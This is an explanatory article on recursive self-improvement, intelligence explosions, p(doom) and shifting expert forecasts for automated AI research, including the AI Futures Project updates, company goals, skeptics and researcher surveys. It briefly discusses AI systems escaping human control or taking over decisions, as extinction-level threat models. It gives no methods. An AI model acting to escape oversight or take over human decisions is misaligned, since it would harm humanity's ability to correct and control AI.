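# When AI might improve itself: expert timelines, and why some researchers refuse to put a number on extinction

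## What do recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and p(doom) mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with humans doing less and less of the work. It is the most discussed route to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people who study this process, and some who are working to bring it about, think it could end in human extinction or something close to it. "P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability of such an outcome.

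For decades these ideas were discussed mostly by a few statisticians and philosophers and on internet forums. By 2026 they were part of large companies' plans. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the leading AI companies aim to automate their own research and development (R&D). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper.

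### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime code-breaking with Alan Turing, published the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

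Good wanted people to build the machine soon, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depended on it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast is now listed on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions of this kind.

The argument's weak point is the word "unquestionably". Good's premises imply that a machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how long the next step would take. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor manages a gain of 5%, and each later gain is again half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but capability levels off about 21% above its starting point. If the gains instead hold steady or grow, capability keeps multiplying, and logic alone is not enough to determine which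 would happen.

### How the loop works

The philosopher Toby Ord traces the name "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to a 2001 text by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly. It covers a company whether its human staff still do nearly all the research or its AI does all of it, and an AI whether it edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. It also applies whether the gains explode or fizzle out. Someone can therefore truthfully say that RSI has begun when nothing dramatic is happening, so it helps to ask how much of the improvement process AI is carrying out.

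In rough outline, recursive self-improvement begins when a company gives its AI systems part of the research work, such as writing code, running experiments or proposing ideas. This extra labor helps the company find better algorithms and training data sooner, and it uses them to build a more capable AI system. The company then uses the new system for research too. Because this system can do tasks the previous one couldn't, a larger share of the research speeds up in the next round.

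Chan and colleagues concentrate on a loop that runs through software alone, because better software can go back into research almost at once, whereas better chips need factories and years of lead time. They acknowledge that technologies have helped improve themselves before, as when engineers use better chips to design still better ones, but they think AI differs because it might take over more of the work. They calculate that if AI reached the level of expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing hardware could support the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

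The early stages of recursive self-improvement are already under way. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. That is a steep rise, but the figures come from one company reporting on itself, and most of the work still involved humans more closely.

### Four things that people run together

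People discussing RSI often don't distinguish between AI that assists researchers, AI that fully automates AI research, an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence. The first two describe how much of the research AI does. An intelligence explosion is a sharp, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Superintelligence is a level of ability, which AI could in principle reach quickly or slowly.

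Forecasters need more precise milestones than these, and the most widely used ones come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the group. Its later updates tied two of the milestones to choices that a company would make. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) did this for coding, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) did it for research as a whole.

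| Milestone | Definition | Place on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Advanced assistance: humans may still direct the research |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI | Full automation of AI research |
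| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work | Beyond AI research, short of superintelligence |
| Superintelligence | AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | The far end of the path |

The definitions of AC and SAR compare a company that has only AI with one that has only people. A real company can have both, and it may keep employing engineers after AC arrives if the mixture works better than AI alone.

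Reaching one point on this path does not guarantee reaching the next. For example, if coding takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before, because someone has to decide what to try and interpret the results. The AI Futures Project calls that skill research taste, and treats it as the main difference between AC and SAR. AC itself may require much more than useful coding assistance. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI was making software engineers twice as fast, and that AC would correspond to a speedup of about twenty times.

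Full automation need not set off an explosion either. The difficulty of finding new advances may grow faster than the AI workforce, a balance that growth models express as a quantity called r. Experiments also need computing power, which adding researchers does not increase. Some steps also take time, and Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can last three months or more, however talented the researchers are. When the AI Futures Project ran its model many times with different assumptions, some runs went from SAR to superintelligence within months. In others, the explosion stalled, and reaching superintelligence required more computing power.

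Those slower runs also show that superintelligence does not require an explosion. An explosion could also happen without superintelligence. Ord points out that several recent models of explosive growth track how cheaply AI can do research, but not how intelligent it is. In these models, the amount of research labour explodes, giving a company an enormous staff of AIs roughly as capable as human researchers. This differs from a machine that outthinks everyone, though Ord treats it as a lower bound because the staff could also work on making AI more intelligent. AI might also advance rapidly in mathematics or hacking, where a computer can check the answers, well before it surpasses people in general.

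Some writers see less separation between the stages. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that a company with a SAR could use it to build better AI and would quickly end up with a TED-AI or a superintelligence. He may be right, but "quickly" is a prediction about r, computing power and training time, and does not follow from the definitions. Mowshowitz also accepts that RSI has no single starting moment, and lists several events that people mean when they discuss their "timelines", from the arrival of an AI system with some stated ability to the point where human decisions no longer affect the outcome. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, so two people who both answer "2028" may disagree completely if they have different milestones in mind.

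### Existential catastrophe and p(doom)

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguishes it from other disasters mainly by its permanence. In *Existential Risks*, he counts a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as an "endurable" disaster because humanity could eventually recover. By the same reasoning, a future in which everyone survives but AI systems permanently take over all important decisions from humans could count as existential.

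P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) means the probability of an event A. People differ over which outcomes, time periods and conditions they include, which the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* criticizes.

The term p(doom) developed in the rationalist community, a movement that formed around blogs such as LessWrong and tries to apply probability theory to everyday reasoning. Its earliest known use appears to be a May 2009 LessWrong comment by a programmer, Tim Tyler, who was making fun of people who worried about doom. Tyler observed that people had predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and wondered why they had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. He suspected that they wanted attention or a heroic part to play.

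For years p(doom) remained insiders' slang. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn the public about AI. In May of that year, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Conversation's *AI is an existential threat just not the way you think* describes executives and safety researchers offering their p(doom) figures around that time. By December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) was explaining the term to general readers as a score out of 100, with a high score making you a "doomer".

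### Probability as a degree of belief

An insurer who gives a driver a 10% chance of an accident this year bases that figure on how often thousands of similar drivers have had accidents. A "10% chance of extinction" can't be calculated this way, because nobody has a record of thousands of civilisations that built superintelligence and how many of them survived.

p(doom) is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief, and need not be a measured frequency. A probability of 10% can be understood as the confidence you would have in drawing the red ball, without looking, from a bag of one red ball and nine white ones. People often use such probabilities for events that happen only once, such as a particular election or trial.

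Degrees of belief are personal but subject to rules, the best known of which is Bayes' theorem. It governs how new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a forecaster is 20% confident that a company will fully automate its research by a certain date. A report then appears that would be three times as likely if the company were on course as it would be otherwise. The forecaster multiplies the 20% by three, leaves the other 80% unchanged, and rescales the two to add up to 100%, which gives 60 parts out of 140, or about 43%. A second forecaster who started at 5% and interpreted the report the same way would move to about 14%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree because they started with different probabilities.

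Good belonged to this school. According to Gizmodo, he disbelieved in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, because a belief held at exactly zero can never move, whatever evidence turns up. (Multiplying zero by three, or by three million, still gives zero.)

The rules of probability keep a set of beliefs consistent, but they don't supply the starting point, which matters a great deal when evidence is thin. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. He has also told CNN, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports, that anyone who gives a figure like that is making a wild guess based on a gut feeling. Other people who share his doubts decline to put a number on their gut feeling.

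Yet a date for automated AI research is also a subjective probability. No company has ever fully automated its AI research, so there is no past frequency to use here either, but researchers still make forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Chan and colleagues, more cautiously, extrapolate recent trends to AI that completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. They name extinction as the extreme possibility if humans lose control of such systems, but give no probability for it in that discussion.

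Many experts will discuss the year in which AI might take over AI research, sometimes to the nearest quarter, but decline to give the chance that this ends in extinction, although either answer would be a degree of belief about something that has never happened. Some still declined in September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described millions of people discovering that AI researchers exchange estimates of this chance.

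## When do forecasters and AI companies expect AI research to be automated?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the most detailed, expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. Other close observers of the field thought this less likely than not, or named dates between 2028 and the early 2030s. OpenAI was aiming for March 2028. Several of these dates had moved by a year or more since the start of 2026, so readers need to know when each forecast was made as well as which milestone it refers to.

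### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The group became widely known through *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues that it released on April 3, 2025. In the story, AI coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI overtakes humans around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo's median was already 2028.

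His collaborators expected it to take longer. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder (AC), was 2030, although the group's model at the time gave December 2028. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the timelines forecast behind the scenario, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters predicted.

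The group pushed its dates back in December 2025, when it released the AI Futures Model. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki, 2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gave the model's central dates as May 2031 for AC and July 2034 for superintelligence. Working with the same model, Kokotajlo put his personal median for AC in late 2029 and Lifland put his in early 2032. Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Journalists treated this as a retreat. The Romanian site HotNews.ro, drawing on the Guardian's reporting, said in its headline that he had changed his mind (*Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026).

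About three months later, Kokotajlo changed his forecast again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2, 2026) moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of coding task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Both forecasters had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months. After seeing results for newer models, Kokotajlo revised his estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half.

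Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he expected AC to require at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months. So a good part of the shift in his forecast came from his judgment of how capable an AI coder has to be, which METR's data could not settle.

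The August 2026 update changed the method more than the dates. Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's engineers, and perhaps no finite length would be. Lifland and colleagues therefore gave most weight to coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version of their method subtracts one from the uplift, so that no speedup counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 for August and 20 for AC, so the result has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. At his doubling time of five months, AC would arrive about 21 months later, in May 2028.

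The forecast depends heavily on inputs that are hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic employees, corrected for one unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring AC forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo thought uplift in August could plausibly have been as low as about 1.04, which would push AC back to spring 2030. The full model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

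Less than three months later, on November 10, Lifland and colleagues made a much larger change, writing that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027. Lifland's median for SAR had been about 2030, according to a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. The group's 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 comes from the same update. The update followed a METR study of Anthropic from the inside, which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's parameters had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

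Several methods gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The AI Futures Model itself gave the earliest date, a median of February 2027 for SAR, when restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate for November. The median moved later when the runs also had to match a slower pace in May.

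Several of the methods depend on data about one company, which makes their agreement less convincing. METR was also unsure of its own estimate, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical pace. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

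| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (AC) | Early 2032 (AC) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (AC) | Mid-2030 (AC) |
| August 2026 | Around the end of 2028 (SAR) | About 2030 (SAR) |
| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) |

The milestones in the table get harder as the dates get closer, so a forecaster who once expected AC in 2028 and now expects SAR in 2027 has shortened their timeline by more than a year.

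The forecasters also changed their assumptions in August. Before then, they had not settled whether their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, and some assumed there would be none. Since then, they have all forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, SAR could therefore arrive well after 2027 without showing that the forecast was wrong.

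### What other forecasters expect

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a 60% chance that an AI will build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. This milestone is close to SAR but stricter, because it rules out any human help.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard technique for training chatbots on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave a shorter and more alarming forecast in a November 2026 interview. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him describing AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have little chance of controlling. His estimate is not far from the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% for TED-AI, because TED-AI only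 has to equal the top experts and superintelligence is therefore harder to reach.

Christiano said he had changed his mind because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science and the recent evidence from METR and Anthropic. He said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. In a lecture that month, covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he accepted that the current pace can't last indefinitely, but saw no evidence that it would slow within four years.

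Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the view of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If she is right, AI is already greatly speeding up research at one company. This is a claim about the present, not a forecast of when the company could do without its researchers.

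The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline more than most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. He thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months.

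Patel's main reason is how quickly AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving famous open problems in mathematics. He accepts that AI is much better at proving things than at inventing new fields of study, but thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works and can find out by trying it. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. This is nearly the definition of TED-AI, so his forecast is less extreme than it sounds.

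Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed slightly with the AI Futures Project. On November 18 he put the probability of SAR in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thought some people were overreacting to METR's study after months of ignoring similar statements from AI companies. In *AI #194*, published the previous week, he advised readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for life still being mostly normal in 2029.

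Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave later dates in August. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), he suggested that AI might fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031, and that superintelligence might follow in 2032 or 2033. He said this before METR published its study. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate, so his August dates may no longer represent his view.

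| Forecaster | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 2026 | AI that builds its successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | August 11, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Possibly 2030 or 2031 |
| Halstead | August 16, 2026 | AC | 60% by January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, if there is no deliberate slowdown |
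| Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Patel | November 13, 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, if developers do not slow down |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 18, 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |

### Company goals and commercial interests

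OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had an "internal goal" of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro. His statement doesn't give a probability of success, and a company can set a deadline it expects to miss, because an ambitious date helps direct money and staff toward a project. "Automated AI researcher" is also a looser term than SAR, and OpenAI could reasonably apply it to a system that still worked best alongside people.

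Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, projected at Davos in January 2026 that AI would be handling most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). This is a weaker milestone than AC, since a company whose AI handles most of the engineering may still need engineers for the rest.

The next month Amodei gave a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, says that Amodei expected it within a few years and possibly in 2026, but was less firm about these earlier dates, so the 90% applies only to the ten-year estimate.

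Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai were vaguer, and neither named a milestone that an outsider could check. The Random Archivist, in *2027*, quotes Brin saying on October 14, 2026 that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with its researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later, Pichai said AI was already speeding up Google's training and release of models, and that he expected recursive self-improvement to speed them up further over the next twelve months.

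Anthropic has also avoided giving a date in some of its official statements. Its essay *When AI builds itself* describes "early signs" of AI speeding up AI development, according to the company Apolo's blog. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement might be closer than many people believe, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

These companies have a financial interest in the subject because investors will pay more for a business that may soon own millions of automated researchers. Pichai made his remarks on a call with investors. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*, two weeks after METR published its study of the company. Outside forecasters can also have ties to AI companies. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project worked at a venture capital firm that had invested early in Anthropic, according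 to Astral Codex Ten. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he made his November forecast as an individual.

However, a wish to promote AI does not explain these forecasts very well. Lifland and colleagues used theirs to call for a pause, or at least a much slower pace, and Christiano also wants to slow down. In June, Anthropic asked for the world to have the option of pausing frontier AI development. Clark's newsletter carried a similar appeal from about 1,337 employees of AI companies, who asked the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. The signatories, many of whom would lose money if the world took their advice, included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

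Company insiders also see models and internal data before anyone else, so discounting everything they say would discard good evidence. Readers can give more weight to insiders' descriptions of what AI does now, which outsiders like METR can sometimes check, than to the dates they predict for future advances.

### Skeptics and later dates

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, at first endorsed METR's findings but then became uncomfortable with what people were inferring from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (November 22, 2026), he accepts that the study is evidence about the automation of AI research but objects to treating it as evidence about the next step, from SAR to TED-AI. An AI that is superb at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or management to match experts in those fields, and that data could take a long time to collect.

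The November forecast depends heavily on that step. If SAR has a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, TED-AI has a 50% chance, and TED-AI never comes first, then TED-AI must follow by the end of that year in two out of every three cases in which SAR arrives. Someone could agree with the AI Futures Project about SAR and still think TED-AI very unlikely in 2027. Tadepalli is unsure how serious the data problem is, but he is right that METR's study does not address it. He also suspects that Anthropic's extra computing power for experiments explains part of the company's acceleration.

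The writer and technologist Ramez Naam objects to the evidence used for the earlier steps. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real research work than in benchmarks, which need answers a computer can grade. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. AI would have to complete long, messy projects in ordinary workplaces to persuade him.

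His argument has a gap, which he acknowledges. He makes little use of data from Anthropic, whose acceleration changed the other forecasters' minds, because the company hasn't released enough detail. Both sides could be describing their evidence correctly if AI is helping Anthropic more than its rivals, or if AI can greatly speed up a company's research while still failing at long tasks.

The best-known skeptics mostly set out their positions before the evidence of late 2026. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed AI 2027 as a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro, which quoted him early that year. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explained his much longer timelines in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which FutureSearch discusses. When Patel asked what was holding back AI agents, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." He was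 judging agents by whether they work in practice, and coding agents have improved enormously since then.

Yann LeCun and François Chollet use different tests for AI. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that human-level AI needs to learn how the physical world works and plan within it, which he thinks language models cannot do. Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. An AI could take over most of the work at an AI company and still fail both tests, so SAR in 2027 would not by itself prove either of them wrong.

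Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, said early in 2026 that many people had pushed their dates back over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were. He thought a scenario like AI 2027 would require AI to gain many more skills that are useful in the complexity of the real world, and that enormous inertia would delay any complete change in society, according to HotNews.ro. Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, but institutions could still be slow to change even if SAR arrived next year.

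A forecast that readers debated on Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. One commenter offered to bet on what would happen to employment, but noted that the forecast's central scenario allowed up to ten more years for AI to be doing half of those jobs. Mass unemployment could therefore be a late sign that AI has automated research.

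Others doubt that asking for a date makes sense. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French nonprofit SaferAI, told journalists that the term "artificial general intelligence" was useful when AI could only play chess or Go, but has lost much of its meaning now that systems are quite general. 一色 (Isshiki) thought AI 2027 was close to fortune-telling when he first read it. He expects AI to reach a real turning point, but believes people will recognize it only in hindsight. That was his experience with ChatGPT, which he at first considered overhyped.

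## What do surveys and interviews of AI researchers show?

Most people who publish forecasts of automated AI research have followed the subject for years, and many hope to influence how it turns out. Most AI researchers have never published such a forecast, so surveys and interviews are the main way to learn what they expect. Many of them take automated AI research seriously as a risk, but their dates for human-level AI are typically decades later than the dates the AI Futures Project gave in November 2026. Their answers also change greatly with the wording of the question.

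### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to discuss AI that automates AI research. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed. They found seven of them through papers on automated research or intelligence explosions, eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences, and the other ten through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. The interviewers had asked those participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

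Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the remaining five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

Field read the transcripts and devised the categories for the answers. For the charts that compare groups, Anthropic's Claude read the transcripts one at a time and sorted them by each participant's position, with "unsure" as an option. No second person coded the interviews independently, so it is hard to know how much the counts depend on one reader's judgment. The paper also gives two different figures for one question. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research AI increasingly to themselves, but in the main text the figure is half of the 20 who gave a clear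 answer. Six of those 20 had mixed views, and different ways of counting them may explain much of the difference.

Participants largely agreed about the early stages. Seventeen described AI that first becomes very good at coding, then takes over larger parts of research, and eventually runs whole research projects. They disagreed about what would come next and how hard it would be to reach. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell which were good. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five.

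Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 both ranked the risk highly and expressed such doubts.

These views are compatible. In 18 of the interviews, participants said that automated research would make other AI risks worse, for example by bringing dangerous abilities sooner. In 17, they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Even a moderate acceleration could have both effects, so the 20 did not necessarily expect an intelligence explosion. The interviewers also asked participants to compare this risk with others after a long conversation about automated research, which may have made the risk seem more pressing.

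### The divide between companies and universities

Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought the path to automated AI research was already fairly clear, and that steady improvement would be enough to get there. Academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because experts often can't recognize such ideas in advance.

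Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a company researcher who expected gradual change and disliked the "all or nothing view" of recursive self-improvement.

People on each side had explanations for the other's views. Company researchers said they discussed these scenarios regularly and their leaders encouraged it. A former company researcher said people inside had watched AI improve for years while one objection after another turned out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises about AI. A PhD student said anyone who raised intelligence explosions at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More skeptical participants pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

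Some company researchers also said that people who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, employees could be more confident because of who joins, regardless of what they learn there. The four former employees have inside experience but no longer work there, so their views offer a weak test. Field and colleagues found their views on the path mixed, which suggests that experience alone does not make current staff confident. But four people are very few, and people may leave a company partly because they doubt its plans.

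Later evidence has weakened one of the academics' objections. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Favaro and Clark compared decisions about AI research made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. AI is therefore useful for at least some of the judgments that participants expected to be difficult. The PhD student's main concern, however, was inventing a new approach, which is still harder than choosing well between research options.

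The interviews also suggested a geographical divide that may not be real. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there doubted an intelligence explosion was possible and that Chinese companies cared more about applications, but a few interviews are poor evidence about a whole country. In the much larger 2023 survey described below, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others. Both findings could be right, because Asia is much larger than China and someone can expect human-level AI soon without expecting an intelligence explosion.

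### Why one survey gives both 2047 and 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, then the largest survey of its kind. The answers are still widely quoted, though they are now more useful as history than as a forecast. The survey's design also shows how much the wording of the questions affects the answers.

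Grace and colleagues asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

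An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap therefore makes little sense as a forecast. The survey assigned questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views, and self-selection cannot explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, participants had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon or an electrician may make full automation seem more distant. Some participants may also have estimated when employers would actually replace their workers, despite instructions not to.

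A second experiment varied how the question was asked. Half of the participants were given fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take AI to reach them. The other half were given fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and estimated probabilities. The 50% point for machines that can do every task was 17 years away (about 2040) when participants estimated years and 34 years away (about 2057) when they estimated probabilities. The published date of 2047 gives both forms equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

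Analysts disagree about how to use such answers. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats 2047 as the researchers' real view because he thinks they reason more clearly about tasks. He would use 2116 only to compare with other answers to similar questions. AI Impacts' reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, instead recommends combining the answers to the two questions and showing how widely individuals differ.

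Mowshowitz may be right about the tasks, but readers who choose the answer that looks more reasonable are relying partly on their own opinion of AI. Combining the answers avoids that choice but produces a date in between that neither group gave. The simplest explanation for such large shifts may be that many respondents had no settled date in mind before they were asked.

Participants also answered questions closer to automated AI research. They gave AI an even chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, by about 2042. Another question was when "AI researcher" would become a fully automatable occupation. Katja Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that people skipped this question more than any other, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

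### Do 53% of researchers expect an intelligence explosion?

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that 53% of respondents to the 2023 survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely, but the survey does not support this claim. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published her article.

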